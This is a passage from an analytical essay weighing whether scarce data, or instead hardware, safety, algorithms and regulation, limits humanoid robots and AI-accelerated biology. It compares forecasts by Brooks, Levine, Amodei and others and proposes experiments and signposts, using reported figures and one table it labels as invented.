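To show how much touch matters, he cites an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden, in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbled repeatedly, failed to pick up a match from the table and took four times as long. A human hand has about 17,000 sensitive touch receptors in its hairless skin, about 1,000 of them at each fingertip. Tesla planned to train its robots on recordings from workers wearing five cameras, and the humanoid maker Figure planned to use first-person video, but neither method records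 touch.

Brooks concludes that the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away. In *Five new technology predictions for the next decade* (2025), he predicted that the dexterity of robots in use would remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that Brooks thinks investors in humanoids are wasting their money.

The match experiment is weaker evidence than it looks, because the woman learned to light matches before she lost her sense of touch, while a robot could learn from the start to rely on other sensors. A reader raised this objection in a comment on the essay, and Brooks answered that he was arguing only against learning from ordinary cameras alone, which is a narrower claim than his title suggests.

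Later experiments support the narrower claim. Touch sensors more than doubled DreamZero's success on three delicate tasks, but this took only a small number of touch recordings, which weakens the case for a ten-year wait. However, the robot learned the tasks one at a time, so a machine that could handle anything in a kitchen might need a great many sets of recordings.

Brooks and Levine disagree most about whether robots need a new idea. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (2026), Brooks estimates that new research ideas take ten to twenty years to reach solid laboratory demonstrations. If recording and replaying touch is such an idea, and serious work on it began in 2025, the demonstrations would come between 2035 and 2045, and products later. Levine thinks researchers already have roughly the right pieces and need to work out how to combine them. His 2030 date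 is plausible if touch is one more sensor to add to models that already work.

### A century of biology in ten years

Amodei's forecast starts when "powerful AI" arrives, by which he means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He kept this definition in *The Adolescence of Technology*. In 2024 he thought such a system could arrive as early as 2026. In Patel's 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he thought it was a few years away. AI now meets part of the definition, since it has proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove, but no model that Epoch AI tested in November 2026 met the standard Epoch expects of its own employees.

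He names five limits that even a very intelligent system would face:

- Cells, animals and machines work at their own speed.
- Some data doesn't exist. Particle physicists, for example, have many clever theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them.
- Some systems are too chaotic to predict.
- Laws, ethics and people's habits rule out some shortcuts.
- Nobody can break the laws of physics.

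Amodei thinks biologists lack good data more than they lack large amounts of data. They need measurements that separate one effect from thousands of others, or that show what happens after an intervention. Results from the cell-prediction contests also suggested this.

Amodei still expects a tenfold acceleration because he estimates that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of biology's progress. Most of these discoveries are new ways to measure or alter living things, and scientists could often have made them sooner. For example, biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial defence system behind CRISPR, but took another 25 years to turn it into a general gene-editing tool, because they lacked the idea rather than the data. However, his examples are all successes. Nobody has counted the equally promising ideas that failed in the laboratory, and an AI with many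 more ideas would need many more experiments to find the good ones.

Drugs also have to pass clinical trials. Amodei blames much of the delay on drugs that barely work, and a standard rule of thumb supports him. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drug's benefit at the usual level of statistical significance, a trial needs roughly

$$n\approx\frac{16}{d^{2}}$$

patients in each group, where d is the benefit divided by the normal variation between patients. If d is 0.2, each group needs 400 people. If d is 0.8, it needs 25. Regulators approved the COVID-19 vaccines in nine months, and Amodei thinks two would have been enough. He expects delays of about a year for a drug that works well.

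Even when a drug has a large benefit, though, a trial can't show it until the disease has had time to progress. Suppose a cure takes three attempts, each building on the last. Three one-year trials would fit easily into Amodei's five to ten years, but three-year trials would take nine years in total, leaving almost no time to discover the drugs.

Kapoor and colleagues give Amodei's forecast as an example of "technological determinism", the view that superintelligence will sweep aside every obstacle. That is a little unfair, since his essay lists many obstacles. The main difference is that they expect human and organisational change to set the pace, while Amodei expects AI to find ways around most limits over time. They also criticise people who call clinical trials the bottleneck without asking whether drug testing itself could become faster, for example by doing more of it on computers.

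They also see a "growing chasm" between tasks where a program can check success and open-ended ones. In a test of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers written by leading AI agents. This matters for Amodei's timetable, which depends on AI inventing new methods of biology, among the most open-ended kinds of research.

### Would automated researchers still have to wait?

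Lifland and colleagues drew a very different conclusion about research, estimating that AI alone was making AI progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast. They based this on an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as the historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was responsible for roughly 80% of the acceleration (2^0.8 is about 1.7). Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026.

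All of them now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers choose to slow down substantially. Their methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. Once it arrives, a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without AI. The rejected papers don't contradict METR's estimate, because AI can double the speed of a human-directed team and still write bad papers on its own. But a company can dismiss its researchers only once AI no longer needs their direction.

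The AI Futures Project has revised its dates in both directions. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) made 2027 their single most likely year for human-level general AI, although their median dates were somewhat later. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate later revised to about 75%. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for fully automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. A few months of new evidence can shift these forecasts, although the scenario's timing has held up better than many people expected.

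The latest forecast gives a date for AI researchers but not for robots or medicines. Lifland and colleagues describe their top-expert AI as able to automate all white-collar work. Among people who expect physical automation soon, some think millions of AI researchers would solve the shortage of physical data by inventing better algorithms and simulators. Others, including Amodei, think the AI researchers would still spend much of their time waiting for experiments and machines.

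The best argument for the first view is that today's methods use data inefficiently. A person can learn a new manual task in a few attempts, whereas a robot may need hundreds of thousands of hours of pretraining. Better design has already made up for much missing data. V-JEPA 2-AC and DreamZero, for example, beat rivals trained on far more video or robot data. A large team of better AI agents might also build thousands of robot simulations. It is hard to be sure that no method could get around a given data shortage.

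However, no algorithm can work out a quantity that nobody has measured and that doesn't follow from what people already know. An AI doing research can't deduce how slippery a particular jug is, or how an untested cell will respond to a drug. It also has to test whether its ideas work. In Wu's full test, each model had 6,000 attempts of up to three minutes, or up to 300 hours of robot time.

A simple model shows how much the waiting matters. If a research project needs n rounds of experiments, one after another, and each takes w weeks to run and p weeks to plan and analyse, the total time is

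$$T=n\,(w+p)$$

If a laboratory project needs 20 rounds of experiments, each with two weeks for the cells to grow and four weeks of human thinking, it takes 120 weeks. An AI that thinks instantly would cut this to 40 weeks, a threefold improvement. To match Amodei's tenfold acceleration, it would have to finish in 12 weeks, reaching the same result in only 6 rounds. Faster thinking alone can't do that. The AI would have to choose much better experiments, or run so many side by side that it could answer several questions in each round.

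On present evidence, automated researchers would make more progress without new data in robotics than in cell biology. Engineers know the basic physics of objects, and video and simulation already contain much of what a robot needs to learn. Predicting how cells respond still requires measurements from real experiments. Automated researchers would still need trials on real robots to show that a method works, so even in robotics they would save more time on training than on testing.

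### Delays that more data wouldn't end

If robots arrive late, the cause could be hardware problems that better data wouldn't fix. Brooks notes that nobody has built jointed robot fingers strong and durable enough for factory work, and that the standard gripper, with two parallel jaws, dates from the 1960s.

Walking robots also have a safety problem. Current humanoids balance by using powerful motors to correct each wobble, and a falling robot's metal legs can swing hard into anybody nearby. Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-size one. He calculates that a robot twice as tall is about eight times as heavy and its weight falls from twice the height, so toppling releases about 16 times as much energy. More walking data might make falls rarer, but it wouldn't reduce the energy of each fall.

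An apparent employee of Agility Robotics, which makes the humanoid Digit, commented on Brooks's essay that factories can already use humanoids in areas separated from people. The commenter called the company's 24-month plan to make a robot safe enough to leave those areas conservative. The plan would finish sometime in 2027, depending on when the 24 months began. Brooks replied that all timelines are conservative until they aren't. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, imagine general-purpose robots helping in care homes in 2036, and say this will remain fiction unless somebody solves the safety problem.

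Cost and regulation can cause delays of their own. Brooks's forecast allowed five years between a working but expensive home robot and an affordable one. Clinical trials take time even when the drug and the data are ready. Narayanan and Kapoor write in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that the use of AI in safety-critical fields lags decades behind its invention. More data can shorten some of these delays, for example by convincing a regulator that a robot is reliable, but people would still have to change rules, retrain staff and replace equipment.

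The words in a forecast can also change meaning before its target date. Brooks expects humanoids to get wheels instead of legs, and often simple grippers instead of hands, and companies to keep calling them humanoids. If factories are full of such machines in 2036, Brooks and Musk's supporters could both claim to be right.

One of Brooks's forecasts shows how a date can be right for the wrong reason. In 2018 he predicted that no robot would be able to help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as getting out of bed, washing and using the toilet, before 2028. In July 2026 he marked this as correct 18 months early, because nobody had reliably demonstrated even one of those tasks. But in 2018 he had assumed that research funders would respond to the coming shortage of carers by paying for the basic research. They didn't, so the delay doesn't show how long properly funded work would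 have taken. If someone had predicted the same date because robots lacked data, the correct date would be equally weak evidence for that explanation.

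## What would show that scarce data is, or is not, the limit?

An experiment can show whether a lack of data held a robot back if engineers change only the amount of data. The date when the robot arrives can't show this.

### Double the data and nothing else

Engineers can test whether scarce data is a limit by keeping the robot, model size, training procedure and tasks the same while changing the amount of data. They train one copy of the model on some amount of data and another on twice as much, drawn from the same sources in the same proportions. If the second copy succeeds clearly more often, data was a limit. If it doesn't, the engineers should look to the hardware, the algorithm or the way they measure success.

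Suppose a company tests two versions of a robot that pours water from a wet jug, and an attempt succeeds only if nothing spills. One version has only cameras. The other also has touch sensors, and its training recordings include their readings. Each version makes 400 attempts. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Invented success rates | 10,000 hours of data | 20,000 hours of data |
|---|---|---|
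| Cameras only | 60% | 62% |
| Cameras and touch sensors | 74% | 83% |

The difference between two of these percentages has a standard error of about 3 points. The camera-only robot gains 2 points when its data is doubled, which could easily be chance, so there is no sign that data was its limit. Touch sensors add 14 points without any extra hours of data. Once the sensors are fitted, doubling the data adds another 9 points, so data is now the limit. The company would be right to buy sensors first, but it would still need more recordings later.

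An easier way to check the hardware is to have a skilled operator steer the camera-only robot while seeing only what its cameras see. If the operator spills as often as the model does, more of that operator's recordings will probably not help much.

Doubling the data once can also be too small a step to show whether data is the limit. Dyna Robotics, a Californian company with robots in hotels and laundromats, pretrained versions of its Dyna-2 model on 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1 million hours of egocentric video, with the same mix of sources each time. It then trained each version on the same robot data for 14 tasks. According to gmagazine, the versions pretrained on 100,000 hours or less never turned the key of a lockbox, but the million-hour version did so in 90% of attempts. An engineer who had stopped at 100,000 hours might have wrongly concluded that the robot's fingers were the limit.

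The algorithm can also make data look less useful than it is. When Dyna trained models to predict only movements, they memorised their examples as the data grew. Models that also learned to predict future video did better on all 39 robot tasks in the comparison, at every data size.

Sometimes the test is misleading. In *Open-HumanWAM*, success in clean simulated scenes stayed between 87.4% and 89.0% as human data grew from 100 to 50,000 hours, although the model kept getting better at handling new conditions. In *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*, topicqueue describes a worse case, in which an independent team tested LeWorldModel, a small world model, with two procedures its developers had published. The same trained network scored 14% with one and 84% with the other.

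The nearest real equivalent of the invented table comes from *Xiaomi-Robotics-1*. For household jobs in unfamiliar homes, doubling the data from 10,000 to 20,000 hours raised the success rate by 6 points, to 75%. The engineers also varied the model's size with the data fixed at 20,000 hours. The success rate was 61% with 2.6 billion parameters, 75% with 5.1 billion and 79% with 10.5 billion.

The engineers concluded from prediction errors that data was the main bottleneck, but the robots' results are less clear. The first doubling of the model's size added 14 points, more than twice the gain from the last doubling of the data. On shoe tidying, the three models scored 58%, 75% and 92%, which would fit 7, 9 and 11 successes in 12 attempts. If the tests were that small, gaps of 4 or 6 points in the average could be chance. Both data and model size seem to have limited performance, but it would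 take hundreds more attempts to tell which mattered more.

### Eight signposts

Outsiders can't run such experiments on a company's model, but they can watch for the effects. On the scarcity view, physical and scientific AI will lag until somebody collects enough of the right data, while on the substitution view, other data, simulation or computing power can fill most of the gap.

| What to watch | Scarcity view predicts | Substitution view predicts | When to expect a reading |
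|---|---|---|---|
| Robot success as human recordings pass 1 million and then 10 million hours | it levels off well short of reliable work | it keeps rising | 1 million now, 10 million perhaps in 2027 or 2028 |
| Robot data needed for each new task | minutes for easy tasks, many hours for delicate ones | minutes for nearly all tasks | within a year |
| Success on unfamiliar tasks in outsiders' tests | far below developers' own results | close to developers' own results | within a year |
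| Contact-heavy tasks learned from simulation alone | success only with rigid parts and loose fits | success with cables, cloth and tight fits | first results within a year |
| Cell models against simple baselines | accuracy rises only with new experiments | accuracy also rises with larger models and existing data | yearly contests, but about five years for the largest new datasets |
| Rounds of experiments per drug or material | about the same as now | far fewer | a year or two for materials, much longer for drugs |
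| Price and volume of robot-grade recordings | both rise | price falls while volume rises | within a year |
| Share of training budgets spent on data | it rises | it falls | whenever developers publish it |

### Past a million hours

Dyna's experiment gave the first result at a million hours. The table shows the model's error in predicting people's movements in new videos, its error in predicting robots' movements before it had trained on any robot data, and its average score on the 14 tasks.

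| Hours of human video | Error on people | Error on robots | Score on 14 robot tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.062 | 0.180 | 20% |
| 10,000 | 0.057 | 0.174 | 28% |
| 100,000 | 0.056 | 0.124 | 45% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.054 | 0.117 | 53% |

The error on human video barely changed after 10,000 hours of data, yet the robots' scores nearly doubled. Someone who looked only at that error would have concluded that more data had stopped helping.

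Like EgoScale's straight line, the one in *UniWAM* can't continue. It is L = 0.03205 − 0.00302 ln(D), with D in hours, and it reaches zero at about 41,000 hours. Dyna fitted a power law to its error on robots instead:

$$L = 0.306\,D^{-0.0713}$$

This predicts an error of about 0.097 at 10 million hours, 15% below its prediction for 1 million. But the last tenfold increase in data lowered the measured error by only 6%, and another 6% drop would bring it to 0.110. The two forecasts are so close that the robots' scores will be a better guide than the error.

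Other groups have also seen steady gains. Topicqueue reports that the Chinese company JD found no levelling off between about 5,300 and 53,000 hours. *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* (易, 2026) reports that Nvidia's GR00T 2, released in November, rose from 50% to 70% progress on 72 real tasks as it was trained on more human video. Dyna, JD and Nvidia all ran their own tests, but 27 of the 39 tasks on which Dyna measured robot error come from a public dataset, so another laboratory could check part of Dyna's curve.

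Dyna Robotics (2026) describes a "clear path toward 10 million hours". Demand on that scale already exists. *피지컬 AI 학습비 낮출 '1인칭 영상' 가공 경쟁 본격화* (조, 2026) reports that one American supplier of robot training data was asking the video-analysis company Twelve Labs to process at least 7.3 million hours a year, though some of that may be the same footage analysed twice. If scores flatten at 10 million hours, that would support the scarcity view, but a model too small to absorb the data, or repetitive footage, could produce the same curve.

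### Robot data for each new task

Nvidia reports that GR00T 2 attempted 50 tasks its robot had never done. It succeeded 40% of the time on average with no demonstrations, 71% with one per task and 95% with five, which took less than three minutes of robot time. Docca (2026), in *Practice Makes Precise*, says the model completed 40 of the 50 tasks at least once without demonstrations. That is compatible with the 40% average, because Docca counts a task as completed even if the robot succeeded only once in several attempts.

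Other developers report larger amounts. GEN-1 needed about an hour of data per task. Xiaomi's model averaged 75% on four difficult new tasks, such as refilling a printer, with about nine hours of data for each, while π0.5 averaged 40% with the same data. Dyna's robots reached 50% at untwisting a bottle cap after about ten minutes of demonstrations. Google DeepMind (2026) says its on-device model can adapt to a new robot body with a few hours of data.

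Much of the spread from three minutes to nine hours probably comes from which tasks each company chose. The robot's shape also matters. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) notes that EgoScale used a hand built much like a human one and needed only about four hours of robot data to link human and robot movements.

These figures also leave out robot data used in earlier training. GR00T 2's pretraining included 23,500 hours of teleoperation, or 470 hours for each of the 50 test tasks. If the same pretraining served 1,000 tasks, that would fall to under 24 hours each. The substitution view would be well supported if the total, including pretraining, fell while the list of tasks grew. At Nvidia the total has risen so far, from about 32,000 hours of robot demonstrations and human video combined for the earlier GR00T 1.7 to about 436,000 for GR00T 2.

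### When somebody else chooses the tasks

Dyna compared Dyna-2 with its older model, Dyna-1, at customers' sites that were new to both. Both had passed nearly every test in the company's own building. At the new sites, Dyna-2 met the production standard 87% of the time and Dyna-1 46%. Operators who had not helped develop the models graded the results. The older model's drop of more than 50 points shows how much a company's own tests can overstate a robot's performance.

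A model with no specialised robot training appears to have overtaken specialised models on RoboDojo, a public benchmark. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which is mainly for coding and reasoning, scored 64.9% on the benchmark's simulated two-armed tasks, according to 易. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, scored 27.6%, and Xiaomi's specialised model had completed about 14% of its attempts. Anthropic ran the test itself, and has published videos but no success rates for real robots.

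This result is some evidence against the scarcity view, since web-trained models have improved faster at these tasks than robot data has grown. It also makes robot benchmarks harder to interpret, because a robot company's score could rise from collecting more recordings or from starting with a better general model. Training the new model on only the old recordings would show how much of the gain came from the model.

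In an Nvidia experiment, GPT-6 Astra completed 74.8% of the tasks in a different simulated benchmark but took an average of 18.56 seconds to choose each action. That is fast enough to move a block on a table but too slow to catch a jug as it slips. A real-time test would show whether general models can replace data on fast movement, or only data on what to do next.

### Contact learned in simulation

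Earlier assembly robots that learned in simulation inserted real pegs in 85% of attempts and real drawers in 15%. Developers have since moved on to gears, cables and small components. Docca describes how a company called MicroAGI trains GR00T 2 to swap Ethernet cables in simulated workspaces that AI agents build and calibrate, but gives no success rate. GR00T 2 had already learned from hundreds of thousands of hours of real recordings, so the example doesn't show what simulation can do alone. A clean test would need a model trained without any recordings of real robots or hands at work.

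The simulators can be checked directly. Topicqueue describes GAUGE, a benchmark that compares three physics engines with measured movements in 14 families of tasks. No engine was accurate on all 14, and the largest errors involved sudden impacts, fast-moving cloth and soft solid objects. If those errors shrink but robots still fail, the cause is probably something other than the simulator, perhaps play in the robot's joints or a camera that can't see the gap.

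### Cells and laboratory time

For cell biology, the latest figure is CellGemma's 49% of the achievable signal, but its developers changed several things at once. To separate the effects of interventions and undisturbed cells, somebody could train the same network on a quarter, half and all of the 15,905 interventions, then do the same while varying only the number of undisturbed cells. If accuracy rises with the number of interventions, laboratories will have to pay for more experiments, but if it rises with the number of undisturbed cells, existing archives can supply more of the data needed. If accuracy levels off in both tests, measurement noise could be the reason, so a score relative to the achievable signal is more informative than raw accuracy.

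Laboratory time is harder to interpret, because the share of a project's time that goes to experiments rises whenever AI makes planning faster, whether or not scarce data is the limit. The number of rounds of experiments is a better test, since a model that can already predict much of the answer should need fewer rounds to reach the same result.

GPT-5 took six rounds of experiments to cut the cost of making a protein by about 40% in Ginkgo's laboratory. The number of rounds means little unless we know how many rounds human scientists would need for the same protein with the same robots. Even that comparison could mislead, because a team might need fewer rounds if it tested more mixtures in each one. For medicines, clinical trials would still take years, however few experiments came before them.

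### Prices and budgets

*The One Nine Thesis*, Rintamaki's forecast for robotics in 2026, puts high-quality real-world data at $40 to $60 an hour, and sometimes above $100. At $50, a million hours would cost $50 million, and the 876 million hours in Goldberg's gap would cost about $44 billion. Equipment is a small part of this. Topicqueue mentions an open design for a head-mounted camera rig with parts that cost under $200, or less than 10 cents an hour over 2,000 hours of use. Most of the price is therefore probably wages and labelling, so it depends on where the workers live.

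The price of robot training data is informative only alongside the volume sold. If both rise, buyers want more data than people can supply. If the price falls while the volume rises, recording has become cheaper. If both fall, buyers have found something better or run out of money. Nvidia has published 100,000 hours of first-person video that is free to copy, as web text was. GR00T 2's training set has 17 times as many hours of such video as of teleoperation, which suggests that developers are already choosing the cheaper kind.

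How developers divide their spending between data and computing power should show which they believe is holding them back, because a sensible company spends its next dollar where it expects the larger gain. At $40 to $60 an hour, the recordings used for GR00T 2 would have cost $17 million to $26 million in total, and video from head-mounted cameras should be cheaper. Developers rarely publish what they spend on computing power, so outsiders have to infer the split from how developers behave.

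Xiaomi's behaviour suggests that computing power was the limit. Its engineers had more than 100,000 hours of recordings but used only about 20,000 in the experiments on data size because of their limited computing budget, though they trained the final model on all of the recordings. Doubling the data from 10,000 to 20,000 hours raised success by 6 points and would have cost about $500,000 at Rintamaki's middle price. Using a larger model raised success by 4 points. If Xiaomi published the computing cost of that model, readers could compare which change improved success more per dollar.
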